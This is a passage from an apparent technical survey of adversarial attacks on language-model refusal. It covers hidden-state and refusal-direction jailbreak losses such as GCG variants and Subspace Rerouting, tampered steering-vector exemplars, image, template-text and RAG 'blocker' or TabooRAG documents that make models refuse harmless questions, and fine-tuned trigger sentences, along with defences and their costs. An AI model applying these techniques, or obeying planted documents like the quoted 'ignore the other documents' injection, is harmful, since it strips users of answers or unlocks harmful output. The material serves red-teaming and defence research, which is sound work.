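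| Llama-2-7B, 500 steps | 41.9% | 57.5% | 86.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, 4,000 steps | 82.8% | 84.4% | 98.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, 500 steps | 37.3% | 67.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, 4,000 steps | 92.0% | 72.1% | 92.2% |

The hidden-state loss mostly made the search faster. On Llama-3-8B, a long search that targeted only output words reached nearly the same result. Someone testing an induced refusal should therefore compare it with a plain GCG search for an opening such as "I cannot", which may work just as well given enough time.

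### Three ways to define the region of compliance

In *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025) compared three hidden-state losses within one framework, Subspace Rerouting. They optimised all three with a search adapted from GCG. To find the relevant directions, they paired 60 harmful requests from AdvBench with harmless versions that differed by only a few words. For example, a request to devise a way of hacking a government database became a request to devise a way of securing it. Such close matching should keep topic and sentence structure out of the directions.

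The probe variant trains a linear classifier at each chosen layer and looks for a suffix that makes the classifiers label the prompt harmless. The steering variant works with the refusal direction. If the original prompt's projection at a layer is $z_0$, the loss is

$$L(s)=\big(\langle h(x\,\|\,s),\hat r\rangle-(1+a)z_0\big)^2$$

summed over the chosen layers. With $a=-3$, for instance, the target projection is twice as large as the original and has the opposite sign. A further term penalised changes at right angles to $\hat r$, but it made little difference. The attention variant picks out the attention heads that contribute most to refusal and searches for a suffix that makes their outputs small.

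Winninger and colleagues filtered out explicit refusals by keyword, had a language model judge the rest, and checked ambiguous cases by hand. They compared the variants with nanoGCG, an improved version of GCG:

| Model | Probe | Steering | Attention | nanoGCG | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 91% | 95% | 94% | 85% | 12% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 88% | 53% | 14% | 6% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80% | 40% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
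| Gemma 2 2B | 84% | 54% | 34% | 53% | 0% |

The attention results are weaker than they look. On Qwen, targeting random heads in the late layers worked about as well as targeting the heads that Winninger and colleagues had identified, so the 94% is not evidence that those particular heads matter. On the other models, the figures are based on several attempts per request.

The gap between the probe and steering variants is harder to explain. The classifiers' weights pointed in nearly the same direction as $\hat r$, so the two losses should give similar results. Winninger and colleagues suspect that they chose a poor steering loss. The gap may arise because the probe loss is close to its minimum for any state well inside the harmless region, while the steering loss is lowest at a particular value at each chosen layer and rises if the state overshoots it.

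The probe variant took about 18 seconds to produce a jailbreak on Llama 3.2 1B, whereas a single nanoGCG attempt took 94 minutes. It needed as few as three added tokens. The search can stop at the last targeted layer, so some attacks ran only a third of the model.

The success rates depend on which classifier scores the answers. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, the thesis that introduced ActGCG, reports that a different classifier gave substantially lower scores to the steering variant's published outputs.

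### Refusal phrases and harmful answers

The clearest example of this problem is Activation-Guided GCG, the method in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*. It replaces GCG's loss on output words with one of five losses on the refusal direction. Four of them are averages of squared projections over a set $S$ of layers $\ell$ and token positions $i$:

$$L_S(s)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(\ell,i)\in S}\big\langle h_i^{(\ell)},\hat r\big\rangle^2$$

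The narrowest loss, Single, covers only the last token at layer 14. Layer covers every token at that layer, Token covers one token position at every layer, and All covers every token at every layer. The fifth loss, Negative, uses the same token and layer as Single but doesn't square the projection, so minimising it keeps pushing the projection below zero.

For each loss, the researchers ran 200 steps on Llama-2-7B-Chat to find one suffix that would work for many harmful requests. They kept the suffix with the lowest loss and tried it on new requests. The phrase test counted a reply as a success if it contained none of the listed refusal phrases. Llama Guard (a safety classifier) and the HarmBench judge assessed the content of the replies. The last row of the table shows the effect of deleting the refusal direction from the model's hidden states, without any suffix.

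| Method | No refusal phrase | Unsafe by Llama Guard | Harmful by HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified request | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GCG on output words | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Token | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Layer | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Negative | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Single | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| All | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Direction deleted | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The widest loss scored almost as well as deleting the direction on the phrase test, but it barely worked according to the HarmBench judge. The last row shows that the model can produce harmful answers when the direction is missing, so the low HarmBench score isn't due to a lack of knowledge. The suffix removed the usual refusal wording, but the model then wrote something other than the requested answer. It may have declined in different words, misread the request or drifted to another subject, and the scores don't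 distinguish between these possibilities.

The paper concludes that suppressing refusal everywhere is more effective than targeting one place, and suggests that models may represent refusal across many layers and tokens. The phrase scores support this, but the narrowest loss did slightly better on HarmBench, and differences of a few hundredths from one suffix per method are weak evidence either way. The paper also notes that GCG has reached 88% on this model with enough steps, so a score of zero after 200 steps is mostly due to the short search.

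Deleting the direction also affects every token of the reply, whereas a suffix may lower the projection only for the first few words, after which the model returns to refusing. In an example from Winninger and colleagues, Gemma opened with "Sure, here's a tutorial" and then said that it couldn't provide information on illegal activities. A test based only on the opening words would have counted this reply as a successful attack.

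Incoherent output can also pass a phrase test. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* describes Soft-GCG, which optimises a probability distribution over tokens at each suffix position and gradually narrows it to a single token. On the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million parameters, Soft-GCG got the maximum score of 1.00 on the phrase test, but the model had become incoherent.

The phrase test works better for induced refusals than for jailbreaks because it detects the intended effect directly. A reply to a yoga question that says "I cannot fulfil your request" is very probably a refusal. A jailbreaker instead treats the absence of refusal phrases as a sign of success, but many kinds of reply lack them.

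Missing an unusually worded refusal is also a safer error in an induced-refusal experiment, which counts it as a failure, than in a jailbreak experiment, which counts it as a success. In the first row of the table, neither judge found a harmful answer to any unmodified request, yet 39% of the replies contained no phrase from the list. If every reply was a refusal, the list missed 39% of them, and it could miss a similar share of induced refusals.

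False positives are still possible, as the replication on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed. A sensible test would therefore include measuring how often the phrases appear before the attack and reading a sample of the replies afterwards.

### When a lower loss gives a worse result

Winninger and colleagues compared loss with attack success in a single search on Llama 3.2 1B. The search produced 160 candidate suffixes in 16 seconds, and 92 of them worked. The suffix that their judge scored highest had a loss of 0.11. The one with the lowest loss, 0.076, failed completely, so an attacker who kept only that suffix would have missed all 92 that worked.

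This difference in selection makes the published success rates hard to compare. Lin and colleagues and Fu and colleagues ran the HarmBench judge during the search and stopped at the first answer it classified as harmful. Their rates therefore measure how often the search produced any suffix that passed the judge. Activation-Guided GCG kept the suffix with the lowest loss and judged it afterwards, which is a harder test of whether the loss tracks the behaviour. It also had to find one suffix for many requests, while the others could search separately for each.

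An attacker trying to induce refusals can test candidates during the search with little compute, because searching a short reply for refusal phrases is usually enough to tell whether the model has refused. The attacker can therefore use the hidden-state loss to propose candidates and choose among them by whether the model refuses.

Optimised text can also reach a low loss while making the model answer a different question. In Winninger and colleagues' tests, this happened often with long suffixes and with text placed before the request. Llama answered nearly all requests about bombs with recipes for cakes that promised an "explosion" of flavours. Other answers contained Python classes named "Bomb". They attribute the Python answers to their sample prompts, which came from a collection where 46% of requests concern cybersecurity. The direction found by the search separated the training examples,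 but part of it represented programming.

A refusal mean computed from the same prompts could push a yoga request toward computing vocabulary, which might lower the loss without causing a refusal. The cake recipes matter less here, because even an off-topic refusal denies the user an answer.

### Which layers have to move

A suffix can move one layer's state to the intended side and still fail, because later layers can undo the change. Winninger and colleagues tested this with the probe variant on Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, using a three-token suffix. When they targeted layer 5 alone, the classifier at that layer relabelled every prompt as harmless, but the states at later layers returned to the harmful region and the model refused every time. Targeting layers 5 and 14 succeeded in 54% of attempts, and targeting layers 5, 10 and 14 succeeded in all attempts.

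Fu and colleagues found that a search can succeed with one layer if that layer is late enough. On Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, their success rate rose sharply around layer 10, levelled off after layer 15 and declined after layer 25. Both studies suggest that a third of the way through the model is too early. Winninger and colleagues didn't test layer 10 or 14 alone, so their results don't show that a search needs three layers.

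The decline in the last layers matters for anyone who chooses a layer by how well a classifier detects refusal there. Fu and colleagues suggest that by then other tokens have already received the refusal information through attention, so changing the state at one late position can't remove it. If an attacker instead wants to cause refusal, a change made late can affect the first word of the reply while leaving the earlier layers of the prompt's tokens as they were, and the model may then go on to answer.

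Optimised text may change a model's hidden states more lastingly than a direct edit. Winninger and colleagues compared the two on 60 harmful prompts, targeting the same four layers of Llama 3.2 1B. After each direct edit, the states drifted back toward refusal. With an optimised suffix, their cosine similarity with the refusal direction stayed negative through the rest of the model, including at layers the search hadn't targeted. The states produced by optimised suffixes were distributed much like those of the same prompts with random suffixes, while the edited states were unusual. The comparison probably overstates the suffixes' advantage, because it used only suffixes that had already succeeded and the suffix search aimed for a larger shift than the edit.

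### Altering the exemplars

An attacker can also optimise the texts from which someone else builds a direction. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* considers people who share steering vectors together with the example texts used to build them. For example, a vector might make a model answer in Spanish. Its texts come in pairs, one with an instruction to use Spanish and one without, and the vector is the usual difference of means. A user can recompute the vector to confirm that it matches the texts, but this doesn't reveal whether someone has tampered with the texts.

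The attack changes a few words in the texts so that the vector also points away from refusal. The search maximises $\cos(v,-\hat r)$, where $v$ is the vector computed from the altered texts. It uses a version of GCG that replaces words only with close neighbours from a list of innocuous vocabulary, such as "letter" with "message", and leaves the instruction that defines the advertised behaviour unchanged. With 20 pairs, changing one text's hidden state moves the vector by only a twentieth as much, but small changes across many texts add up.

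The researchers attacked vectors for four behaviours on each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They altered about 120 tokens per vector, or 6% of those they were allowed to change. The clean vectors were almost perpendicular to the refusal direction, with cosines of at most 0.10 in absolute value. The altered vectors had cosines of 0.22 to 0.59 with the negated refusal direction.

When the researchers added these vectors to the models' hidden states, the models gave harmful answers to between 20% and 55% of harmful requests. With the clean vectors, the rate was about 11% or lower in seven of the eight cases. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote and were instructed to count looping, incoherent or off-topic replies as safe, so this result doesn't have the weakness of a phrase test. The added vectors also worked for their advertised purpose about as well as before, and sometimes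 better.

In a control experiment, removing the component along the refusal direction $\hat r$ from the altered vectors eliminated, on average, 82% of the added jailbreak success and left the advertised behaviour almost unchanged. In the strongest case, a search constrained to keep the cosine at or below 0.10 achieved only 3% of the extra success. The altered words therefore raised jailbreak success mainly by changing the vector's angle to the refusal direction, and a modest change was enough.

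This experiment tests a hidden-state loss on text, but its task is easier than a suffix attack. The text only has to shift an average, and no prompt has to reach the target state, because the user adds the resulting vector directly to the model, usually multiplied by two to four. The experiment also gives a reason to distrust averages built from other people's examples. Someone could alter a collection of refusal examples in the same way, so that the mean refusal state points in a different direction even though every text still looks appropriate.

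An attacker could presumably also tilt a Spanish vector toward refusal, though the paper tests only tilting it away. This attack would be harder to hide. Users don't notice the jailbreak because they try the vector on ordinary requests, where they see only Spanish answers, and never test the requests where the harm appears. If the vector caused refusals of ordinary requests, they would notice in the same tests, unless the attacker could confine the refusals to a topic they are unlikely to check.

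### Reversing the sign

The gradient calculation and token search work equally well for raising or lowering the projection onto the refusal direction, but not every loss can be reversed by changing its sign. Four of the five losses in Activation-Guided GCG square the projection, so their minimum is at zero. If they were negated, any large projection, positive or negative, would give a low loss. Moving a harmless request from −1 to −2 would then lower the loss while taking the request farther from refusal. Negating the unsquared loss works, as does using a squared loss with a positive target value, such as the average projection of refused prompts.

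Winninger and colleagues' steering loss has a similar problem. With $a=-3$, a harmless request whose projection starts at −1 gets a target of +2, which is the right direction for an attacker who wants refusals. But a request that starts at +0.5 gets a target of −1, which is the wrong direction. Harmless requests can start with a positive projection because hidden states often have an offset from zero, so the attacker should set the target in absolute terms.

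Winninger and colleagues reversed the objective in one small experiment, to interpret the refusal direction rather than to attack the model. They left a blank after the words "How to create a" and searched for tokens that would bring the hidden state as close as possible to the refusal direction. In about one run in three, the search filled the blank within seconds with words such as "malware" and "scam", or with slurs. They do not report how often the model refused the completed requests.

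The loss works in this direction, since it can produce coherent text that raises similarity to the refusal direction. But the search succeeded by making the request harmful. Developers want models to refuse requests for malware, so such a refusal wouldn't count as induced. This result fits the evidence that the usual refusal direction mixes harmfulness with refusal, and it means that a reversed attack needs a check on the meaning of its input. Mura and colleagues use such a check in LatentBreak, which accepts a word swap only if another language model judges that the intent is unchanged.

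It also means that the reversed attack has a simple alternative. Anyone who can append text to a harmless question about yoga can append a plainly harmful request, and many models will then refuse the whole message. Jailbreakers have no equally easy option, so doing better than an unmodified prompt is a meaningful result for a jailbreak but a poor standard for an induced refusal. A hidden-state search is worthwhile only if the text it finds is more effective or less conspicuous than an appended harmful request.

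No one has yet measured how difficult the reversed search is. A jailbreak has to overcome training that specifically opposes it and then get the model to write a long, relevant answer, whereas an induced refusal needs only a short reply that developers have trained the model to give. This suggests that models which resist jailbreaks, such as the Llama 3.2 models in Winninger and colleagues' table, could be among the easier ones to push into refusing. However, when the request is harmless, only the added text favours refusal, so the later layers might undo an early shift, as they did in the jailbreak tests.

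Transfer between models also needs its own test. It was poor in the jailbreak experiments. Suffixes that Fu and colleagues optimised on Llama-2-7B worked for 34% of AdvBench requests on GPT-3.5 and 2% on GPT-4. Winninger and colleagues tested four small models and found no transfer in half of the pairings. Lin and colleagues conjecture that each model represents harmfulness differently. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) also aims suffixes at one model's refusal direction, so they would be equally specific to that model. Ordinary alarming words might transfer better than gibberish, because most chat models have learned to respond cautiously to them, but they are also the easiest for a person to notice.

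## Experiments that make models refuse harmless requests

A brief search found no study that optimises an input toward the mean refusal state to cause refusals, or that compares this target with the negated clean state. The nearest work is *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, which optimises suffixes toward a hidden-state target to reduce refusals. Reversing the sign of its steering vector and starting from harmless requests would turn the method into an attack that causes refusals. Winninger and colleagues searched toward the refusal direction, but the words they found made the request itself harmful.

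Researchers have also made models refuse harmless requests without adding a vector to the hidden states, sometimes more than 90% of the time. They optimise an image, a piece of inserted text or a retrieved document towards a target defined on the model's output. These results show how easily an outsider can cause refusals, and they provide a baseline for any hidden-state attack to beat.

### Four attacks and their targets

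Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, alter images. The models they attack accept a picture together with a question. A vision encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a small network called a projector converts these into the language model's input space, next to the question's tokens. Their method, MLLM-Refusal, looks for a change $\delta$ to the picture $x$ that makes a stock refusal $R$ likely:

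$$L(\delta)=-\sum_{M}\sum_{q}\log P_M\big(R\mid x+\delta,\,q\big),\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

The sums run over the attacked models $M$ and a set of questions $q$, and the constraint caps the change to any pixel. The attacker can't know what people will ask about a picture, so a language model generates questions to use in their place. In Shao and colleagues' scenario, a company posts altered pictures online so that a competitor's model refuses to discuss them. This harms ordinary users who upload one, and the competitor loses their goodwill.

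Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, insert short pieces of text into a user's requests. Many chat programs wrap each request in a template stored on the user's computer. An attacker could change this template through a software flaw or by persuading the user to adopt a doctored one, and every request from that user would then carry the inserted text. The main targets are the Llama Guard models, separate classifiers that label a conversation safe or unsafe, and the attack searches for text that makes them more likely to output "unsafe". For Vicuna, a chat model that refuses requests itself, it searches for text that makes "I'm sorry" more likely.

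The other two attacks exploit retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up documents related to a question and gives them to a language model along with the question. If outsiders can add documents, as on a review site or a wiki, an attacker can add one that stops the model from answering. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) calls this a blocker document. A business owner might use one to keep bad reviews out of an AI-generated summary. This harms both the person asking and the people whose reviews the system leaves out.

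Shafran and colleagues build a blocker by copying the question, which gets the document retrieved, and adding tokens that they optimise by trial and error. They choose one of three refusals, based on a lack of information, a safety risk or a risk of false information. After each trial, they measure the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the system's reply and the chosen refusal. The target is thus a vector, but it represents a finished reply and comes from a separate embedding model.

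*When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes TabooRAG, a method that uses readable documents instead. An attacking language model writes a text that makes an innocent question look risky to answer. For a question about someone's identity, for example, it might invent a court order that restricts disclosure. The attacker tests each draft on their own substitute RAG system, and a judge model decides whether the reply is a refusal. If it isn't, the attacking model tries again. Strategies that work go into a library for use on similar questions.

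| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the search aims for | Access during the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLLM-Refusal | Pixels of a posted image | A stock refusal sentence | Weights and gradients of the attacked model |
| Inserted prompts | Text in the user's template | An "unsafe" verdict, or "I'm sorry" | Weights and gradients, or queries alone |
| Blocker documents | One document in the database | A reply that resembles a chosen refusal | Repeated queries to the attacked system |
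| TabooRAG | One document in the database | A reply that a judge calls a refusal | A substitute system only |

### Refusal rates with white-box access

Zhang and colleagues start from the simple alternative of inserting a plainly harmful request, and try to make it less visible. Their search begins with the harmful request that blocks best, then swaps tokens by GCG and deletes the ones that receive little attention. The loss for an inserted text $s$ is

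$$L(s)=L_{\text{target}}(s)+w_1\,\mathrm{length}(s)^2+w_2\,\mathrm{sim}(s,s_0)$$

where $L_{\text{target}}$ measures how unlikely the wanted verdict is, $s_0$ is the original harmful request, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is their similarity in meaning. The success rate is therefore high from the beginning, and the search tries to keep it high while the text gets shorter and less recognisable.

The test requests were everyday questions, programming tasks, maths problems and reading exercises, none of which the search had used. The following rates are for texts that had to work on all these tasks:

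| Model | Inserted after the request | Inserted before it | Inserted at a random point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96.3% | 68.0% | 53.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2% | 92.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 99.9% | 99.8% | 94.3% |

The newest Llama Guard was easier to trigger than the original in every position. Long requests were more resistant than short ones.

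An unrestricted search can make the text conspicuous by leaving recognisable fragments of alarming words in it. When Zhang and colleagues allowed only English words, about 30 characters of text still made Llama Guard 3 block 97.4% of requests. When they also banned a list of toxic words, the rate was 97.6%, but the text grew to about 49 characters. On the original Llama Guard, the ban lowered the success rate to 81.3%. Alarming words therefore help the attack, but the newer classifiers can be triggered without the most obvious ones.

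A Llama Guard verdict is not evidence about the chat model's mean refusal state, because Llama Guard is a separate model and can block a request before it reaches the chat model. The Vicuna result is more relevant because it comes from a GCG search for text that makes the model begin its reply with a refusal, which is the natural baseline for a hidden-state attack. That baseline leaves almost no room for improvement on Vicuna. To show that a hidden-state loss is useful, an experiment would have to test it on a model that resists the simpler search, or show that it finds its text faster.

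MLLM-Refusal also relies on white-box access, and has the further advantage of being able to change pixels in small steps. Shao and colleagues tested four open models on 100 image-question pairs from each of four datasets, and used GPT-4 to identify refusals. LLaVA-1.5 never refused the unaltered prompts from one of the datasets. With altered images, it refused 94% of them when the attacker knew the exact question, and 88% when the attacker had only general invented questions. Across all models and datasets, the refusal rate with general questions was also 88%.

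The models still refused 86% of the time when the altered images were paired with unrelated commonsense questions. This matters because an image stays in the conversation after the user changes the subject. In longer conversations, the effect weakened from 88% to around 70% when the attacker had used only general questions.

Refusal rates were highest for photographs of celebrities' faces. Shao and colleagues suspect that developers train models to be cautious about faces, so these images start closer to a refusal. If they are right, this kind of attack works best where the model already tends to over-refuse.

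Refusals peaked when each pixel could change by about 3% of its range and fell when it could change more. The researchers attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning the image became too specialised to the invented questions. A search toward the refusal mean could have the same problem, because an input that brings one request very close to the mean may have little effect on another.

### Replies that neither refuse nor answer

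Some of the comparison methods produced many wrong answers instead of refusals. Shao and colleagues adapted an earlier jailbreak method by optimising the image toward a refusal with no question present. LLaVA-1.5 then refused only 2% of real questions, but its accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Another adapted method, using general invented questions, led to 51% refusals and 3% accuracy, so nearly half the replies were neither refusals nor correct answers. An attacker who aims for refusal can therefore cause something closer to semantic drift, and measuring accuracy alone would not distinguish the two.

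Similarity is also an unreliable measure of refusal. Shafran and colleagues compared replies to blocked questions with the target refusal and with the system's answer before the attack. In one case, Llama-2-7B said at length that the documents didn't give the number of seasons of a television series. The reply was clearly a refusal, but its embedding had a cosine of 0.34 with the target refusal and 0.78 with the original answer, presumably because the question's subject and vocabulary, which the reply kept, dominated the embedding. Neither similarity separated blocked questions from answered ones, even though the search had been maximising similarity to the target refusal.

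GPT-4-Turbo judged whether each reply answered the question, and a separate search looked for the phrase "I don't know". By this test, blockers stopped six open models from answering between 28% and 73% of the questions they had previously answered. Llama-2-7B was among the most vulnerable models and Mistral 7B among the least.

The three target refusals are not fully distinct. The system's instructions tell the model to say "I don't know" when it can't answer, and the search ends early if that phrase appears, whichever refusal is the target. A blocker aimed at a safety refusal can therefore succeed because the model says it doesn't know. Li and colleagues likewise count a reply as a success if the model refuses or abstains. These success rates are a good measure of how often the attacks prevent an answer, but not of how often safety training is the cause.

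Shafran and colleagues also tested a document that simply instructed the model to ignore the other documents and give the chosen refusal. On one dataset, this stopped up to 90% of questions and often beat the optimised blockers, though it did worse on the other dataset. It was much more reliable when the chosen refusal was a plea of ignorance (82% with Mistral and one of the retrievers) than when it was a safety refusal (21% with the same pair). This approach depends on the model obeying instructions found in a document, which developers train newer models not to do.

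### Models that the attacker cannot inspect

Optimised gibberish mostly fails on models other than the one it was made for. Text that Zhang and colleagues made for Llama Guard 3 blocked 65.8% of requests on Llama Guard 2, 54.8% on Vicuna, 27.8% on the original Llama Guard and 0.7% on GPT-4o. Blocker documents prevented answers to at most 19% of questions when moved between six open models, and at most 13% on eight larger or proprietary models, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5.

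Images transferred even less. MLLM-Refusal caused almost no refusals on models outside the search, where the highest rate Shao and colleagues mention is 8%. They present this as an advantage, since a company wouldn't want its own model to refuse. An attacker can include several models in the search. In a test with only ten image-question pairs, images optimised against three models caused refusal rates of 80% to 90% on those three but no refusals on a fourth.

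LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 both build on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but they have different vision encoders and projectors, so the same picture reaches the language model as different vectors. That difference alone can make the attack fail, so this failure doesn't show that different models represent refusal differently.

An attacker who can query the system can guide the search with its replies instead of gradients. Zhang and colleagues did this with Llama Guard 3 and blocked 85.1% of requests by adding about 12 characters after each one. The attack worked on 52.7% of requests with GPT-3.5 and 15.5% with GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning protects GPT-4o, but this is doubtful because the model doesn't normally write out a chain of thought before it answers. Shafran and colleagues optimised blockers directly against GPT-4o and succeeded on one question out of ten, compared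 with three out of ten for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

An attacker who can contribute training data can cause refusals without searching for an input. Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 on ten harmless requests, each followed by a refusal, and the model then refused 57.4% of new requests. After fine-tuning on 20 examples that tied refusals to an innocuous trigger sentence, GPT-3.5 refused 77.8% of requests containing that sentence. The corresponding rates for GPT-4o were 2.3% and 12.5%.

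TabooRAG is the exception to this weak transfer. In the main experiment, Li and colleagues optimised each document against DeepSeek-V3.2 and then used it on nine models without querying them beforehand. GPT-5.2 failed to answer 76.3%, 68.5% and 94.5% of questions on the three datasets. The system retrieved five documents per question, and the attack document wasn't always among them. If it caused refusals only when it was retrieved, GPT-5.2 declined at least 93% of the time on each dataset when the document was retrieved. Blockers like those of Shafran and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2 from answering between 19.5% and 25.2% of questions in the same tests.

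The substitute model can be small. Documents optimised against Llama-3-8B stopped GPT-5.2 from answering 83.3% of questions from one dataset. The lowest rate across all pairings of nine substitute models with nine attacked models was 42.3%.

In the main experiment, GPT-5.2 wrote the documents, judged the replies and was one of the models under attack, so the result could partly reflect a model's susceptibility to its own writing. That can't be the whole explanation, because five weaker models, starting with no stored strategies, wrote documents that stopped GPT-5.2 from answering 41.7% to 65.7% of questions. Giving these models a library of strategies that GPT-5.2 had collected on another dataset raised each rate by 8 to 14 percentage points.

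Li and colleagues attribute the transfer to what they call alignment homogeneity, the overlap between the risks that different developers train their models to avoid. That is plausible, but the documents may also transfer because many models treat retrieved text as reliable, which is a simpler explanation. If a model accepts a document about a court order as true, it has a good reason not to disclose what the order protects, and a careful person given the same document might also decline. Testing equally credible documents that describe no risk would help to separate the two explanations.

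### What countermeasures cost

Shao and colleagues tested three countermeasures on LLaVA-1.5. Adding random noise to every image reduced refusals from around 90% to nearly zero, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 92% to about 80%. DiffPure, which adds noise and then removes it with an image-generating model, also lowered both refusals and accuracy. One step brought refusals below 20% and accuracy to 82%. A second step brought refusals near zero and accuracy to 78%, and using both steps made the model 13% slower to respond.

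The third countermeasure was adversarial training. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 50 of the altered images and tested it on 50 others. After three passes through the data, the model still refused about 60% of the time, and its accuracy on clean images dropped considerably. Fifty images is a small training set, so this is weak evidence against adversarial training in general. The noise results may overstate how well noise works as a defence, because the attacker had not optimised the images to survive it.

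Zhang and colleagues tested two defences: random changes to the text and a protective prompt optimised to counter attacks. Both reduced the number of blocked requests, but the classifiers then caught fewer than 30% of unsafe prompts and blocked more than 10% of safe ones. A user could avoid this loss of accuracy by inspecting the template instead, since the attack depends on text in a file on their own computer.

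Gibberish in a document is easy to detect by its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text. Shafran and colleagues' blockers had an average perplexity of 291, against 16 for ordinary retrieved documents. Rewording the question also helped, leaving at most 16% of questions blocked. Retrieving more documents helped less consistently. Going from three documents to ten reduced the attack's success rate from 72% to 26% on Vicuna 7B, but only from 60% to 51% on Llama-2-7B.

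Defences against planted instructions gave conflicting results. StruQ trains a model to answer correctly even when a document contains an instruction, and it raised the success rate of optimised blockers in eight of nine comparisons, in one case from 25% to 65%. SecAlign also trains the model away from the replies an attacker wants, and it lowered the success rate to between 5% and 20%. Each comparison used only 20 questions, so small differences mean little. Still, a blocker contains no instruction, so a defence that only teaches a model to ignore instructions would not obviously stop it.

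TabooRAG's documents read like ordinary prose, and their perplexity overlaps with that of clean documents. Prompt-Guard, a classifier that screens new documents for planted instructions, had little effect on the attack. After screening, the documents still made models refuse an average of 62.1% of questions across models and datasets, compared with 37.1% for the best rival method in each setting. One rival, which combined a false safety warning with an instruction to refuse, caused refusals on up to 99% of questions in one dataset before screening and at most 7% afterwards.

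On one dataset, the most effective single filter was a fake-news classifier, which reduced the attack's success rate against GPT-5.2 from 76.3% to 53.7%, but it hardly changed the rate on another dataset. Asking the model to check its own refusal had almost no effect, because the document gave a plausible reason for refusing.

Li and colleagues also removed the invented files, events and dates from their documents. The success rate against GPT-5.2 fell from 75.0% to 11.1%, and they conclude that these details are essential. However, this test included a plausibility filter, and the share of documents that passed it fell from 96.3% to 14.8%. If only documents that passed caused refusals, about three quarters of those documents did so, with or without the details. The details seem to matter mainly for passing the filter, but the comparison is rough because few documents without them passed.

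### Do these refusals end near the refusal mean?

If an image or inserted text makes "I'm sorry" the likely opening, it must move the final-layer state at the last template token to where "I" gets a high score. That state must therefore resemble the final-layer states of refused prompts in whatever determines the first word. The resemblance need not extend to the middle layers, where an attacker would usually set a hidden-state target, because different middle-layer states can lead to the same word.

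The RAG refusals are less likely to fit. Llama-2-7B's reply about the television series began by referring to the context it had been given, which could equally have led to an answer, so the state at the last template token may not yet distinguish a refusal from an answer. Many of these replies also cite a lack of knowledge, and refusals of that kind have a different direction from safety refusals. A refusal mean built from harmful prompts might therefore not represent them.

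TabooRAG should come closest to a safety refusal, since its documents make the question look risky. It probably affects harmfulness first, which then leads to refusal, following the earlier distinction between the two. Li and colleagues' method for measuring hidden states is relevant here. They score instructions by how consistently a model refuses them, then use those scores as weights to compute one average last-token state for refused instructions and another for answered ones. They subtract the mean state of neutral instructions from each average, scale both results to unit length, and take the difference as the refusal direction.

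They then project the state of any new prompt onto this direction and convert the projection $p$ to a score:

$$s=\beta\,\frac{p-\mu}{\sigma}+b$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the projections of 300 safe and 100 harmful reference requests. $\beta$ and $b$ come from a classifier fitted to the same requests, so a score of zero lies on the boundary between safe and harmful. The paper applies this score to the two reference sets and to RAG prompts from four attacks, including TabooRAG and blocker documents.

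A prompt can score strongly positive on this scale and still be far from the refusal mean, because the projection ignores differences at right angles to the direction. The boundary also separates harmful requests from safe ones rather than refused requests from answered ones. The reference requests are short and direct, while all the RAG prompts contain retrieved documents and come from attacks. Without RAG prompts that contain only clean documents, we can't tell how much of a shift comes from the attack and how much from the format.

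In the mistaken refusals that Zhao and colleagues studied, the hidden states lay close to the refused cluster, which is some evidence of convergence. But nobody had optimised those instructions, and an optimised input might cause a refusal through a different mechanism.

The white-box attacks would make this easy to check, because the models are open and the attacks already work. A researcher could record Vicuna's state at the last template token for each harmless request, with and without the inserted text, and measure its distance to the refusal mean at several layers. If the states for the altered requests came as close to the mean as those for refused exemplars typically do, the mean would be a reasonable target for a search. If Vicuna refused the altered requests even when their states were not near the mean, targeting it would restrict the search unnecessarily.

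## Experiments that push a model away from its clean state

An attacker who only wants the answer to be wrong can use a loss that rewards distance from the clean state, without choosing a target state such as a refusal. Most tests of this idea use models that accept sound or pictures, which the attacker can change in small steps.

### One sound against an audio-video model

*SoundBreak* (Hussain and colleagues, January 2026) contains the fullest test. The researchers altered each video's soundtrack but not its images or the question. Their main model was VideoLLAMA2, in which an audio encoder turns sound into vectors that join the video and question tokens in a 28-layer language model. With white-box access, they optimized a single ten-second sound and added it to every clip, looping it for longer clips.

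One of their losses lowers the cosine similarity between the altered and clean hidden states, averaged over all $L$ layers and $N$ tokens:

$$L_{\text{hidden}}(\delta)=\frac{1}{LN}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(h^{(l)}_i(x+\delta),\,h^{(l)}_i(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the clean audio and $\delta$ is the added sound. Apart from a constant, this is the cosine loss for the negated clean target. A second loss applies the same cosine to the audio encoder's output, before the language model processes it. A third makes the correct answer less likely, and three more change the model's attention. The researchers also added all six losses together with equal weights.

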